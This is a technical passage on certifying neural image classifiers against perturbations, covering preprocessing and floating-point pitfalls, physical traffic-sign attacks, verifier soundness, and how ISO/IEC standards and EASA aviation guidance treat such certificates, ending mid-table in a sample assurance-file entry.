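The patch set allows any value for every pixel in the patch, but a real attacker has less freedom in choosing pixel values, because a printer has a limited range of colours and the attacker can't control the lighting or the camera. A patch certificate therefore covers faded ink, glare on the sticker and any pattern someone may invent later.

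The set's limits on size, shape and number are less realistic, because the attacker chooses the sticker and the camera's position changes how it looks. A sticker that appears 32 pixels wide from 10 metres away appears 64 pixels wide from 5 metres, where masks built for a 32-pixel patch give no guarantee. A system that crops the sign and rescales it to a standard size avoids most of this problem, but the sticker's orientation still matters. A 32-pixel square turned by 45 degrees is about 45 pixels across, so it doesn't fit inside an upright 32-pixel square.

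Overestimating the patch size is fairly safe. Xiang and colleagues found that it barely affected accuracy on unaltered images and that certified accuracy fell gradually. If the defender underestimates the size, the guarantee no longer holds. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) makes a related criticism of certificates for medical images, where artefacts may be irregular, overlap or appear in several places.

The set also includes only images in which every pixel outside the patch stays the same. A sticker on a sign can cast a shadow, and resizing or compressing the image can spread the sticker's edges into neighbouring pixels. A slightly larger estimate of the patch size covers the blurred edges, but not a shadow across the rest of the sign.

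In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put several stickers on a real stop sign and caused research classifiers to misread it as a different sign at a range of distances and angles. A certificate for one patch would cover these separate stickers only if a single permitted patch could contain them all. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving. Masking defences don't protect against an attacker who replaces the whole sign, because any mask that hides the alteration also hides the sign.

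Attacks that work on research models don't reliably work on commercial products. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against certain functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research suggested. A likely reason is spatial memorization, a common design in which the system stores the locations where it has detected signs.

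This memory changes how much protection a certificate for a single image gives. If one correct view is enough for the car to remember a sign, an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to fool the system in every view until the car has passed, so a classifier with certificates for only some of those views could still protect the car. An attacker who wants the car to obey a fake sign may need to succeed only once, and a certificate against hiding attacks doesn't cover that case.

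## From the verified network to the deployed system

A verifier works on the numbers that enter a network, but sensor noise and attackers change an image earlier. In between, software resizes, compresses, rounds and rescales the image. A chip then runs the network with finite precision, and a larger system acts on the answer. Any of these stages can keep a valid proof about the network from applying to the deployed system.

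### Preprocessing between the sensor and the network

Let P be the preprocessing, r the raw picture and S the certified set around P(r). The certificate holds at the sensor if

for every permitted raw picture r′, P(r′) lies in S.

The network then gives r′ the same answer as r. If some permitted picture ends up outside S, the answer may still be stable, but the certificate doesn't prove it. For L-infinity changes, a developer can check the condition by following the largest possible change through the steps.

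Resizing computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of old ones. If no old pixel changes by more than ε, the new one changes by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Bilinear interpolation and plain averaging use non-negative weights that sum to 1, so they never enlarge the change. Bicubic interpolation, which gives sharper pictures, has some negative weights. Halfway between two pixels, a common version uses the weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16, which sum to 1 but whose absolute values sum to 1.25. Interpolating across and down the picture squares this factor to 1.5625, so a change of 2 brightness levels can grow to 3.125.

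Clipping replaces values outside the valid range with the nearest valid value, which never moves two values further apart. Many verifiers consider only pixel values from 0 to 1, and bicubic resizing can overshoot that range near a sharp edge, so without clipping the network may receive inputs outside the certified set.

Rounding to whole levels can enlarge a fractional change to the next whole number. For example, 0.49 and 3.615 are 3.125 levels apart, but they round to 0 and 4, which are 4 levels apart. A change of at most 2 levels is still at most 2 after rounding.

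A fixed crop only discards pixels, so it cannot make a perturbation larger in any norm. If a separate detector chooses where to crop, a small change to the picture might move the crop by a pixel, which can change some of the network's input pixels by the full brightness range. The certificate then has to cover the detector's choice as well.

Normalisation is the usual source of unit errors. It subtracts a mean, which doesn't affect differences, and divides by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.2, every change becomes five times as large, so a developer who wants to certify 8/255 in pixel terms must give the verifier a radius of 40/255. Entering 8/255 by mistake certifies a pixel radius of only 1.6/255, which allows changes of just one level in an 8-bit image. If the colour channels have different standard deviations, the pixel ball becomes a box with a different width for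 each channel. Making normalisation the first layer of the verified network avoids the conversion.

The table follows a raw change of 2 levels through one such chain.

| After this step | With bilinear resizing | With bicubic resizing |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 2 levels | 3.125 levels |
| Clipping to the valid range | 2 levels | 3.125 levels |
| Rounding to whole levels | 2 levels | 4 levels |
| Fixed crop | 2 levels | 4 levels |
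| Division by 255, then by 0.2 | 10/255 | 20/255 |

With bicubic resizing, the verifier has to prove robustness at a radius ten times the 2/255 that the developer started with.

Doubling a picture's width and height by repeating pixels doesn't alter the L-infinity size of a change, but it doubles the L2 size, because each changed pixel now appears four times. An L2 certificate with radius 0.5 at the network's input then covers only changes of up to 0.25 at the sensor. A certificate for three changed pixels wouldn't cover even one faulty pixel in the raw picture.

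JPEG compression has no such multiplier. It represents each 8 by 8 block of pixels as 64 numbers and rounds each number to a multiple of a chosen step. One of these numbers is eight times the block's average brightness, so with a step of 16 the file can store only averages that are two levels apart. Changing one pixel by one level can push that number past a rounding threshold and shift all 64 pixels by two levels. If every step is 10, rounding can add an L2 change of up to 80 levels per block. For a 32 by 32 grey picture with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, that comes to about 1.25, more than twice the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5. The problem does not arise if the attacker changes the pixels after compression and uploads the picture in an uncompressed format.

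Randomized smoothing can avoid these problems because its base classifier can be a chain of steps. If the system adds the noise to the raw picture from the sensor, the resizing, compression and normalisation that follow can count as part of that classifier. The L2 certificate then covers changes to the raw picture, although the base classifier has to remain accurate despite the effects of those steps on noisy pictures.

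### Rounding in the network

Most verifiers analyze the network as if it computed with real numbers. The deployed program usually works in single precision, which keeps 24 significant binary digits. Single precision can represent 2^24 (16,777,216) but not 2^24 + 1, which it rounds back to 2^24. The sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is therefore 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, which keeps 53 digits. The order of operations also matters, because 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both.

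A network adds up many products for each neuron, and the software decides the order. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, ran the same weights through five convolution routines, some for CPUs and some for GPUs. The routines usually produced different patterns of rounding error, even in the first layer.

Testing whether such errors matter requires a certifier that makes none of its own. Tobler and colleagues had built one, a machine-checked program that computes Lipschitz certificates in exact arithmetic. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for inputs where this program's certificates were correct for the real-number network but wrong for the network as it runs in floating point. Lipschitz certificates usually understate the true radius, so the slack might absorb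 the rounding error.

A search found false certificates for all three networks tested. Their L2 radii were only about 0.00000004 to 0.000002 in single precision, and about 0.0004 to 0.009 in half precision, which keeps 11 binary digits. At the radii people normally use for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates in single precision.

Murray then changed some of the parameters so that rounding errors grew about a millionfold while the real-number network stayed almost the same. The altered digit classifier was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, the search found another ordinary picture inside the ball that the program classified differently. It also found 204 false certificates for the corresponding clothing network and 370 for the CIFAR-10 network,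 or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. The search can miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher.

In related work that Murray discusses, Szász and colleagues (2025) planted hidden behaviour in networks that depends on the execution environment, such as the arithmetic precision or order of summation. They prove that a verifier can correctly bound the real-number network and still be wrong about the deployed one. Every sound verifier they knew of was wrong about their deployed networks, including verifiers based on bound propagation that handle their own rounding correctly. More careful arithmetic inside the verifier can't fix this, because the deployed network computes a different function from the one the verifier's proof covers.

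Rounding is unlikely to invalidate a certificate at the usual radii for a single-precision network from a trusted developer. The risk is much greater if the supplier of the weights would benefit from a false certificate. Even with trusted weights, a certificate checked against one chip and library needs to be checked again when either changes.

### Rounding in the verifier

A verifier also computes with rounded numbers, so it can be wrong even about the real-number network. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, on a small network designed to provoke rounding errors. They used two commercial solvers and one open-source solver, with 8,500 combinations of settings. In every run, the solvers reported that no counterexample existed, although the allowed region was the whole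 input range and contained inputs of both classes.

Jia and Rinard searched for inputs on which the certificate fails, without changing the network's weights. They trained one network for digits and one for CIFAR-10, took 32 certified images for each, and darkened them until MIPVerify could only just certify them. They tested each image with five convolution routines, for a total of 320 cases, and found an adversarial example inside the supposedly certified ball in 82 of them. Rounding in the solver and in the network may both have contributed. The fastest routine was the least accurate and accounted for 32 of the 82.

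*Getting a-Round Guarantees* shows that unaltered test images can also have false certificates. Its attack found adversarial examples for 9,671 images on an ordinary digit network. A mixed-integer verifier then checked each image at a radius equal to the distance to its adversarial example, and wrongly certified 1,531 of them (15.8%). This failure rate is high, but the test was chosen to be as hard as possible, since each radius was only just large enough to include the counterexample.

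Even the simple formula for a linear classifier, margin divided by dual norm, can produce a radius that is slightly too large. On linear classifiers for pairs of digits, the attack succeeded on up to 23.24% of images when ordinary software measured the size of the change. When the exact size had to be within the radius, the highest rate fell to 0.16%, so most of the apparent violations depended on rounding error in that measurement.

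Randomized smoothing has a more fundamental problem, which *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) illustrates with a classifier that takes a single number as input. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the standard method certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, but the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

The theorem relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of one input and those of its neighbour. In floating-point arithmetic, the last digits of a noisy value can reveal which number the program added the noise to, and a base classifier can react to those digits. Over thousands of pixels, the overlap nearly vanishes. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Voráček and Hein estimate that some image within two brightness levels shares at most about one noisy copy in five million with it. Without assumptions about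 the base classifier, the votes at one image then barely constrain the votes at the other.

They also proved that a classifier built to exploit the flaw can have a certificate of radius 3 at each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, even though every image has an adversarial example within distance 1. On the ordinary networks they tested, correcting the flaw barely changed the results, so the danger again comes mainly from a dishonest supplier.

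### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a safety margin, such as verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that such a margin guarantees nothing, because the size of the error depends on the network. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* reports that one can easily build a linear classifier with adversarial examples even within a radius 0.1 smaller than the computed one.

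A margin is sound only if it comes from a proved bound on the error. Interval arithmetic gives such a bound for the certifier's own calculation. The certifier replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, and reports the lowest possible radius. On random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate from about 50% to zero.

For smoothing, Voráček and Hein round each noisy pixel to a whole brightness level. They sample these levels directly, using random integers and exactly computed probabilities. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 if all images share one set of noise samples, and 31.70 seconds if each image gets its own. On ImageNet, separate samples raise the time from 8.65 to 129 seconds. With shared noise, the chance that any given certificate is wrong is still at most 0.1%, but one unlucky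 set of samples can make many certificates wrong at once.

These methods don't cover rounding inside a deterministic network. Murray's theory, first released in March 2026, does so for Lipschitz certificates. The running program has no Lipschitz constant of its own, because rounding can move its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The theory therefore keeps the constant K of the real-number network and requires

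computed margin at x − Kε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other point of the ball. Subtracting E₁ from the computed margin gives a lower bound on the real-number margin at x. Subtracting Kε extends that bound to the rest of the ball, and subtracting E₂ gives a lower bound on the margin the running program computes there. If the computed margin is 2, Kε is 1.5 and the two error bounds are 0.1 and 0.15, the remainder is 0.25 and the certificate holds. With error bounds of 0.3 each, it would fail even though the real-number check passes. The certifier calculates the bounds layer by layer and checks that no number grows too large for the format.

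The table shows the loss in certified accuracy. For the last column, the certifier also ran each network in double precision before deployment, to replace some worst-case bounds with measurements.

| Images | L2 radius | Assuming real numbers | Allowing for single precision | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
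| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses far more than the others. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the input, and the L2 norm of a CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times the certified radius, compared with 35 times for handwritten characters. The network's size doesn't explain the larger loss, since a network of the same design for the characters lost less than one point.

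Certification takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation of up to about three minutes per network. The method rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. GPUPoly also accounts for rounding, but in single precision its certified accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 network was only 0.02%, even with a smaller perturbation set.

The method certifies nothing in half precision, and the current program handles only fully connected ReLU networks. The method also doesn't cover chips that merge several operations into one or use their own reduced-precision formats. A proof assistant has checked the theory but not the Python program that issues the certificates.

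Fixed-point arithmetic removes rounding error, so the verifier doesn't have to bound it. If all weights and neuron values are whole multiples of fixed steps, sums are exact in any order as long as they fit in the available digits, and the verifier and the network can compute the same function. Jia and Rinard recommend this approach and point to networks with one-bit weights and neuron values, for which sound and complete verifiers exist. The developer has to train the network for coarse values and certify it again, because a certificate for the original doesn't apply to the converted version. Researchers have studied robust training much less for such networks.

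Checkable proofs guard against faults in the verifier. The verifier outputs a proof, and a small separate program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the verifier itself. Producing and checking the proof takes extra time, and exact arithmetic can be slow. For one layer of the CIFAR-10 network, Tobler and colleagues' exact method needed tens of hours for a bound that Murray computes in seconds with controlled rounding. A checked proof can still be about a different function from the one deployed. Tobler and colleagues' certifier was itself machine-checked, but it issued the false certificates described above because its theorem assumed that the network computes with real numbers.

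### Stable frames and safe systems

Even a certificate that holds on the deployed chip covers only one output for one image. A car combines the outputs from many frames, decides when to brake, and changes what the camera sees by moving. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that most verification methods examine the network in isolation. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) points out that safety is also hard to express in terms of pixels.

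Suppose a car needs 15 metres to stop, but its detector recognises a stop sign only within 12 metres. Every frame could have a valid certificate, with "no sign" stable at 20 metres and "stop sign" stable at 10, and the car would still cross the stop line.

Conversely, a system can behave safely even when its detector fails often. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed stop signs with published attack patterns and filmed them from a roadside approach at distances of 45 to 4 metres. They measured how often four object detectors missed the signs at each distance, then used these failure rates in a driving simulator with a complete loop of object tracking, planning and vehicle control. They ran ten simulated drives towards the sign at each of three speeds, 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

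The attacks made the detectors miss the stop sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of cases on average, but the simulated car never crossed the stop line. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. One attack had an average success rate of 53.1%, but the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, and the tracker kept it in memory from there. Most of the attack's successes came at greater distances, where a miss had no consequences.

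Wang and colleagues then designed attacks around the whole system, accounting for braking distance and the sizes at which the sign appears to the camera. These attacks raised the rate of stop-line violations by around 70%. The first result therefore shows that those particular attacks had the wrong target, not that tracking makes a car safe.

The simulation may also have overstated the tracker's performance, because it dropped detections at random. If a detector misses 60% of frames independently, it misses ten in a row only 0.6% of the time. A sticker that causes a miss in one frame will probably cause another in the next, nearly identical frame, so long runs of misses could be far more common on a real road.

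Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) instead verify the whole loop in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. They replace the camera with a small network that generates an image for any vehicle position and any conditions, such as lighting, within stated ranges. Their procedure bounds the images this network can produce, the actions the controller can take in response and the positions that can follow, and repeats this over many time steps. It also searches for starting positions that lead to a collision.

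On a benchmark for emergency braking with greyscale pictures, the procedure settled whether each starting region was safe or unsafe, while the best earlier verifier left 38% of regions undecided. With colour pictures, it settled over 80%. The result applies to a real vehicle only as far as the drawn pictures match those from the real camera, and it doesn't cover an attacker who changes pixels in ways that the drawing network can't produce. A norm-ball certificate covers such changes in a single frame, so the two kinds of proof complement each other.

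### Checks before relying on a certificate

The first five checks need only the deployed program, the verifier and some test pictures.

1. Convert the certified radius into raw brightness levels. An L-infinity radius below one level covers no change that an 8-bit camera can record, and often points to a unit error.

2. Send raw pictures with the largest permitted changes through the deployed preprocessing. Include cases where every pixel rises, every pixel falls, and neighbouring pixels move in opposite directions. A single result outside the certified set disproves the condition for the certificate to hold at the sensor. If all results stay inside, the developer still needs a calculation like the one in the table of preprocessing steps.

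3. Run the test set on the deployed chip and again in double precision, and compare the margins. If they differ by about as much as the certificates have to spare, the certificates are unreliable. Close agreement is reassuring for a trusted network but can't exclude a planted trigger.

4. Give the verifier questions with known answers, such as a radius slightly larger than the distance to an adversarial example. One "proved" shows that the tool is unsound.

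5. Record the chip, the library version, the number format and settings such as how the program treats extremely small numbers. Murray avoided TensorFlow, a common library, for the experiments because it replaces such numbers with zero, which the main theory doesn't allow for. Repeat the third check after every update.

6. If someone else supplied the weights, require a method that is sound for the deployed arithmetic. For smoothing, this includes the way the program generates its noise.

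7. Find the moment at which the system can no longer correct a wrong answer, such as the braking distance, and report certified accuracy for pictures from that moment. Then test the whole system with detection failures that last for many frames in a row.

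## Using certificates in standards and aviation approval

An assessor, such as an aviation authority, has to decide how much a certificate supports the case for approving a system. International standards define some of the terms, and aviation regulators set objectives that the evidence must meet.

A made-up monitor for aircraft bearings illustrates these definitions. It estimates a bearing's remaining life in hours as 500 − 40v − 2t, where v is the measured vibration in millimetres per second and t is the measured temperature in degrees Celsius. It recommends "continue" if the estimate is above 200 hours and "inspect" otherwise. At v = 4 and t = 50, the estimate is 240 hours. If the sensors can be wrong by up to 0.2 mm/s and 1.5°C, the estimate can change by at most 40 × 0.2 + 2 × 1.5 = 11 hours. It therefore stays above 200 hours, so "continue" has a certificate for the whole range of sensor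 error.

### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires

The standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a series called *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, including the deterministic verifiers described earlier. It is a voluntary standard and, like other ISO standards, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

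The developer first has to specify the domain, the set of inputs the network may receive, using clearly defined attributes. For a face detector, these might be a face size of at least 40 by 40 pixels, more than 70% of the face in view, and a limited range of camera angles. The robustness specification should bound these attributes. For the bearing monitor, the domain could be vibration from 0 to 10 mm/s and temperature from 0 to 100°C.

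The standard then defines four properties.

| Property | Question | Example for the bearing monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Does the output stay the same when the inputs vary? | At (4, 50), sensor error cannot change "continue" |
| Sensitivity | How much does the output vary? | Sensor error moves the estimate by at most 11 hours |
| Relevance | Which inputs influence the output most? | Vibration accounts for 8 of those 11 hours |
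| Reachability | Can a system acting in its environment reach a given set of states? | Could a bearing fail in flight if the crew follows every recommendation? |

Local robustness is a stability property, and a Lipschitz constant bounds sensitivity. The proof by Kessler and colleagues that a gliding drone ends up near its path is a reachability result. The table gives the usable definition of sensitivity. One note in the standard seems to reverse that meaning by describing a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output when the input change is informative.

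A stability criterion has to state the domain, the possible outputs and the property the developer expects to hold. Results for two networks are comparable only if both perform the same task and the criterion has the same domain and objective. If one network's certified accuracy is measured at a radius of 2/255 and the other's at 8/255, the two figures therefore don't show which network is more stable.

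Part 1 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is an overview without requirements. It defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances", which is much broader than stability, and notes that neither property implies the other. For readers who use these definitions, "certified stable within sensor error" describes a certificate more accurately than "certified robust".

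### One sample or a whole domain

The ISO/IEC standard illustrates local robustness with a picture that a network correctly classifies as a car. The property holds if the network also returns "car" for every rotation of the picture by up to 5 degrees. The standard lists as a drawback that such guarantees are local to the test sample and "do not extend to other samples in the dataset".

Its stability criterion sounds stricter, because the property must hold within a specific domain and "not just for a specific set of examples". This requirement seems to rule out evidence made up of certificates for individual test images.

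Whether a certificate covers the domain depends on what the developer names as the domain. If the domain is one picture rotated by any angle up to 5 degrees, a valid certificate covers all of it. If the domain is every picture of a car that the system may receive, even 10,000 certificates don't cover it unless their perturbation sets together do. A developer could define the operating domain in one chapter of a file and report "stability over the domain" in another, based on certificates for separate pictures. An assessor should therefore check that the certificates cover the domain named in the stability claim.

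A useful classifier can't meet the criterion over its whole operating domain, because the criterion requires the same decision for every input. The standard recommends the criterion for domains where the expected answer is similar throughout. A developer can divide the operating domain into such parts and verify each one.

Suppose engineers know that no bearing with vibration up to 4 mm/s and temperature up to 60°C needs inspection. The monitor's lowest estimate in that region is 500 − 160 − 120 = 220 hours, so it recommends "continue" throughout. With the worst sensor error, the lowest estimate is 209 hours, and the recommendation stays the same. This proof meets the criterion for that part of the domain and doesn't start from a test sample.

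According to the standard, such global properties are easier to specify when the inputs have a meaning, as in air traffic collision avoidance, where a developer can list the valid values of each input. A developer cannot define the set of all pictures of cars by giving a range for each pixel.

### Statistical evidence in the draft Part 3

Part 3 covers statistical methods. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) is a draft dated 8 December 2025 that the committee circulated for comment, and it is not yet a standard.

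Several of the draft's methods measure how much performance drops under a change, how many tests fail, or how probable a violation is. For each, the developer has to set and justify the pass threshold before the assessment. The draft also requires testing each change separately and in meaningful combinations, where possible.

The draft calls statistical methods that estimate the probability of a violation "not sound", although they can explore the entire input space and find counterexamples. It also covers a method that samples a network's local Lipschitz constant to estimate the smallest input change that would alter the decision. The draft recommends such estimates only for comparing models, so a file shouldn't present an estimated radius as a certified one.

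Randomized smoothing doesn't fit neatly into either part, because it relies on samples but its guarantee covers every point in the ball, with a small probability of error. A developer who uses it should state that probability and explain that the certificate applies to the network's majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Otherwise, an assessor may mistake the certificate for a formal proof about the network itself or for an ordinary noise test.

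Proofs and statistical tests complement each other. For the bearing monitor, a proof covers every combination of sensor errors within the limits, while tests can show how the monitor performs on a new type of bearing, which nobody has a formula for.

### What EASA expects from applicants

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft and equipment. In March 2024, it published Issue 2 of its AI concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. The paper lists objectives for applicants and, for many objectives, the evidence EASA anticipates accepting.

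Six of the objectives concern stability and robustness. The "operational design domain" in the table is the set of conditions under which the machine-learning component is designed to work.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Evidence EASA anticipates | Role of formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | Effects of changed training data, random initialisation and training settings | No mention |
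| LM-12 | Verify the trained model's stability over the whole operational design domain | Cases with input fluctuations, such as sensor noise | No mention |
| LM-13 | Verify the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions | Tests in snow or fog, on inputs from outside the expected distribution, and on adversarial inputs | "Promising", but apparently limited to local evaluations |
| IMP-06 | Verify that converting the model for its target platform has not harmed its defined properties | A list of the properties to preserve, and specific methods to check them | Named as an example of methods that EASA expects to be necessary |
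| IMP-09 | Verify the stability of the converted model | As for LM-12 | No mention |
| IMP-10 | Verify the robustness of the converted model in adverse conditions | Tests in adverse conditions and on unexpected inputs | No mention |

The concept paper therefore suggests formal methods for robustness and comes closest to requiring them for conversion. It isn't entirely consistent about conversion, though, because its introduction to that step also allows the applicant to run the same test data through both versions and show that the results match. The paper is also non-binding, and EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives that applicants can work from until formal rules exist.

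A certificate sized to sensor noise fits LM-12 better than LM-13, although EASA mentions formal methods only under LM-13. But LM-12 applies to the "whole" operational design domain, and LM-16 requires the applicant to confirm that the stability work covers all of it. Certificates around test inputs can't show that coverage by themselves.

For LM-13, EASA also suggests using an exact solver to find adversarial inputs and retraining the model on them. This may improve the model, but any certificates for the old weights no longer apply, so the applicant has to verify the retrained model. Le and Cao found that the share of certified images can vary widely between random seeds, so for LM-11, good results for one trained network are weak evidence that the learning process is stable.

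The last three objectives address differences between the verified network and the program on the aircraft, including changes in arithmetic. An applicant who verifies all the model's properties on the target platform doesn't have to analyse how that platform differs from the one used for training.

### The state of the aviation rules

EASA has started to turn this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. The terms of reference for the rulemaking, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 2 of the concept paper. The objectives in the table are therefore a reasonable guide for planning, but the role of formal methods could still change before EASA adopts a rule. Applicants who intend to rely on certificates should discuss this with EASA early.

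AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, explains that the second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March, but when Ryan's report appeared on 10 September 2026, EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal. The second proposal is also missing from the list of the agency's recent AI documents in a paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a conference that week.

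EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, including operations with no human user present.

Industry is writing its own standard in parallel, which will be numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983. A joint committee of EUROCAE, which develops aviation equipment standards in Europe, and SAE International, an engineering standards body, has worked on it since 2019. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard on best practices for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

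An August 2025 presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and planned a second ballot for March 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due by the end of June 2027.

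According to the 2025 presentation, the first issue of ED-324 will cover only models that are trained by supervised learning and don't change in service. Aviation assigns airborne software and hardware a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no safety effect, and the first issue will exclude levels A and B. It will also exclude information security. A certificate that covers sensor noise could therefore support an argument under ED-324, but a claim about deliberate attackers belongs in the separate security assessment.

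### Studies on aircraft systems

In the ForMuLA project, EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace tested formal methods on an industrial system, a deep network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use its output on the ground. The project produced a report in April 2023, which EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises.

The partners used formal methods and supporting statistical techniques to check data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. They concluded that formal methods can provide evidence for a set of key objectives in EASA's concept paper. They also found that the tools need further development to scale to larger machine-learning applications, and called for research on models with many inputs.

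The network outputs a number of hours, so requiring the prediction to stay the same is too strict. A verifier can instead prove that the estimate changes by less than a tolerance, or that it stays on one side of a maintenance threshold. The bearing monitor has both kinds of guarantee at (4, 50). The task is also easier to approve because the network is used on the ground, where staff can check a doubtful estimate before the aircraft flies. The project is therefore weaker evidence for systems that act during flight.

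ForMuLA's results were meant to inform the robustness work of MLEAP, a two-year project that EASA launched in May 2022 with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. In *MLEAP*, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues describe three test cases, which used either open-source data and models or ones from Airbus.

| Test case | Input | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic control instructions | Speech with noise and different accents | At most 10% of words wrong |
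| Finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft | Photographs | 95% accuracy |
| Avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft (ACAS Xu) | A few measured quantities | Reproduce existing lookup tables completely |

The first two goals concern ordinary performance, and a network could meet them without any certificate. ACAS Xu suits formal verification better because its networks are surrogates for existing lookup tables. The tables give the right answer at each listed point, so a developer can check the network against them without collecting labels. The developer still has to specify the right answer between those points.

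Belkacem and colleagues also tested ways to judge whether a dataset is complete and representative, which matters for any claim about certified accuracy on future inputs. They identified more than fifteen factors that influence the answer. None of the methods they tested could isolate even a subset of these factors, and all needed expert analysis. So although the formula for a 95% confidence bound is exact, its assumption that the test inputs resemble future ones rests largely on judgement.

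Belkacem and colleagues also note that "robustness" can mean something different in EASA's guidance than in other documents, such as ISO/IEC standards. EASA's meaning includes outliers, out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial inputs. An applicant who writes "robust" without defining it may claim much more than the certificate covers.

Camera-based systems remain harder to certify. The runway classifier that Durand and colleagues tested, for instance, had certificates for few images even when the camera could move only slightly. EASA's concept paper includes an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing and a visual landing guidance system studied with Daedalean, but it applies its guidelines to its use cases only in part.

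### Why physical units help

The bearing monitor's limits of 0.2 mm/s and 1.5°C can come from the sensors' data sheets and calibration records, where an assessor can check them, whereas a radius of 8/255 in a photograph has no obvious physical cause.

Checking the radius in physical units also shows when a single radius for all inputs is wrong. Developers often rescale each input to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the monitor's error limits are 0.2/10 = 0.02 for vibration and 1.5/100 = 0.015 for temperature. An L-infinity radius of 0.015 would cover only 0.15 mm/s of vibration error, less than the 0.2 mm/s limit. A radius of 0.02 covers both sensors but also requires stability against temperature errors of up to 2°C, beyond the 1.5°C limit. A box that uses each sensor's measured width avoids both problems.

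The choice of norm matters less when there are few inputs. An L2 radius is √d times the L-infinity radius it covers, where d is the number of inputs. This factor is 1.4 for the monitor's two inputs and 388 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. With only two inputs, a developer may also be able to cover the whole domain with boxes.

Another advantage of sensor error is that it changes the reading but not the actual bearing, so the correct recommendation is the same throughout the box. By contrast, a large enough change to the pixels of a handwritten digit can turn it into another digit.

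Even when inputs have physical units, a data sheet describes only a working sensor, and a loose or broken one can be wrong by any amount. Real estimators may also use a long series of past readings, which multiplies the number of inputs. If each reading may vary independently, the box includes jagged sequences that no bearing would produce, and the verifier may report one of them as a counterexample.

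### A sample entry for an assurance file

The entry below is for the bearing monitor, and its test results are invented. The monitor is a simple formula, so readers can check the first two claims by hand. For a neural network, a verifier would have to compute the bounds.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim 1: one reading | At 4 mm/s and 50°C, the monitor recommends "continue" for every reading within 0.2 mm/s and 1.5°C |
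| Evidence | The worst case is 4.2 mm/s and 51.5°C, where the estimate is 500 − 168 − 103 = 229 hours, 29 above the threshold |
| Claim 2: whole domain | For vibration from 0 to 10 mm/s and temperature from 0 to 100°C, sensor error can change the recommendation only if the estimate is between 189 and 211 hours |
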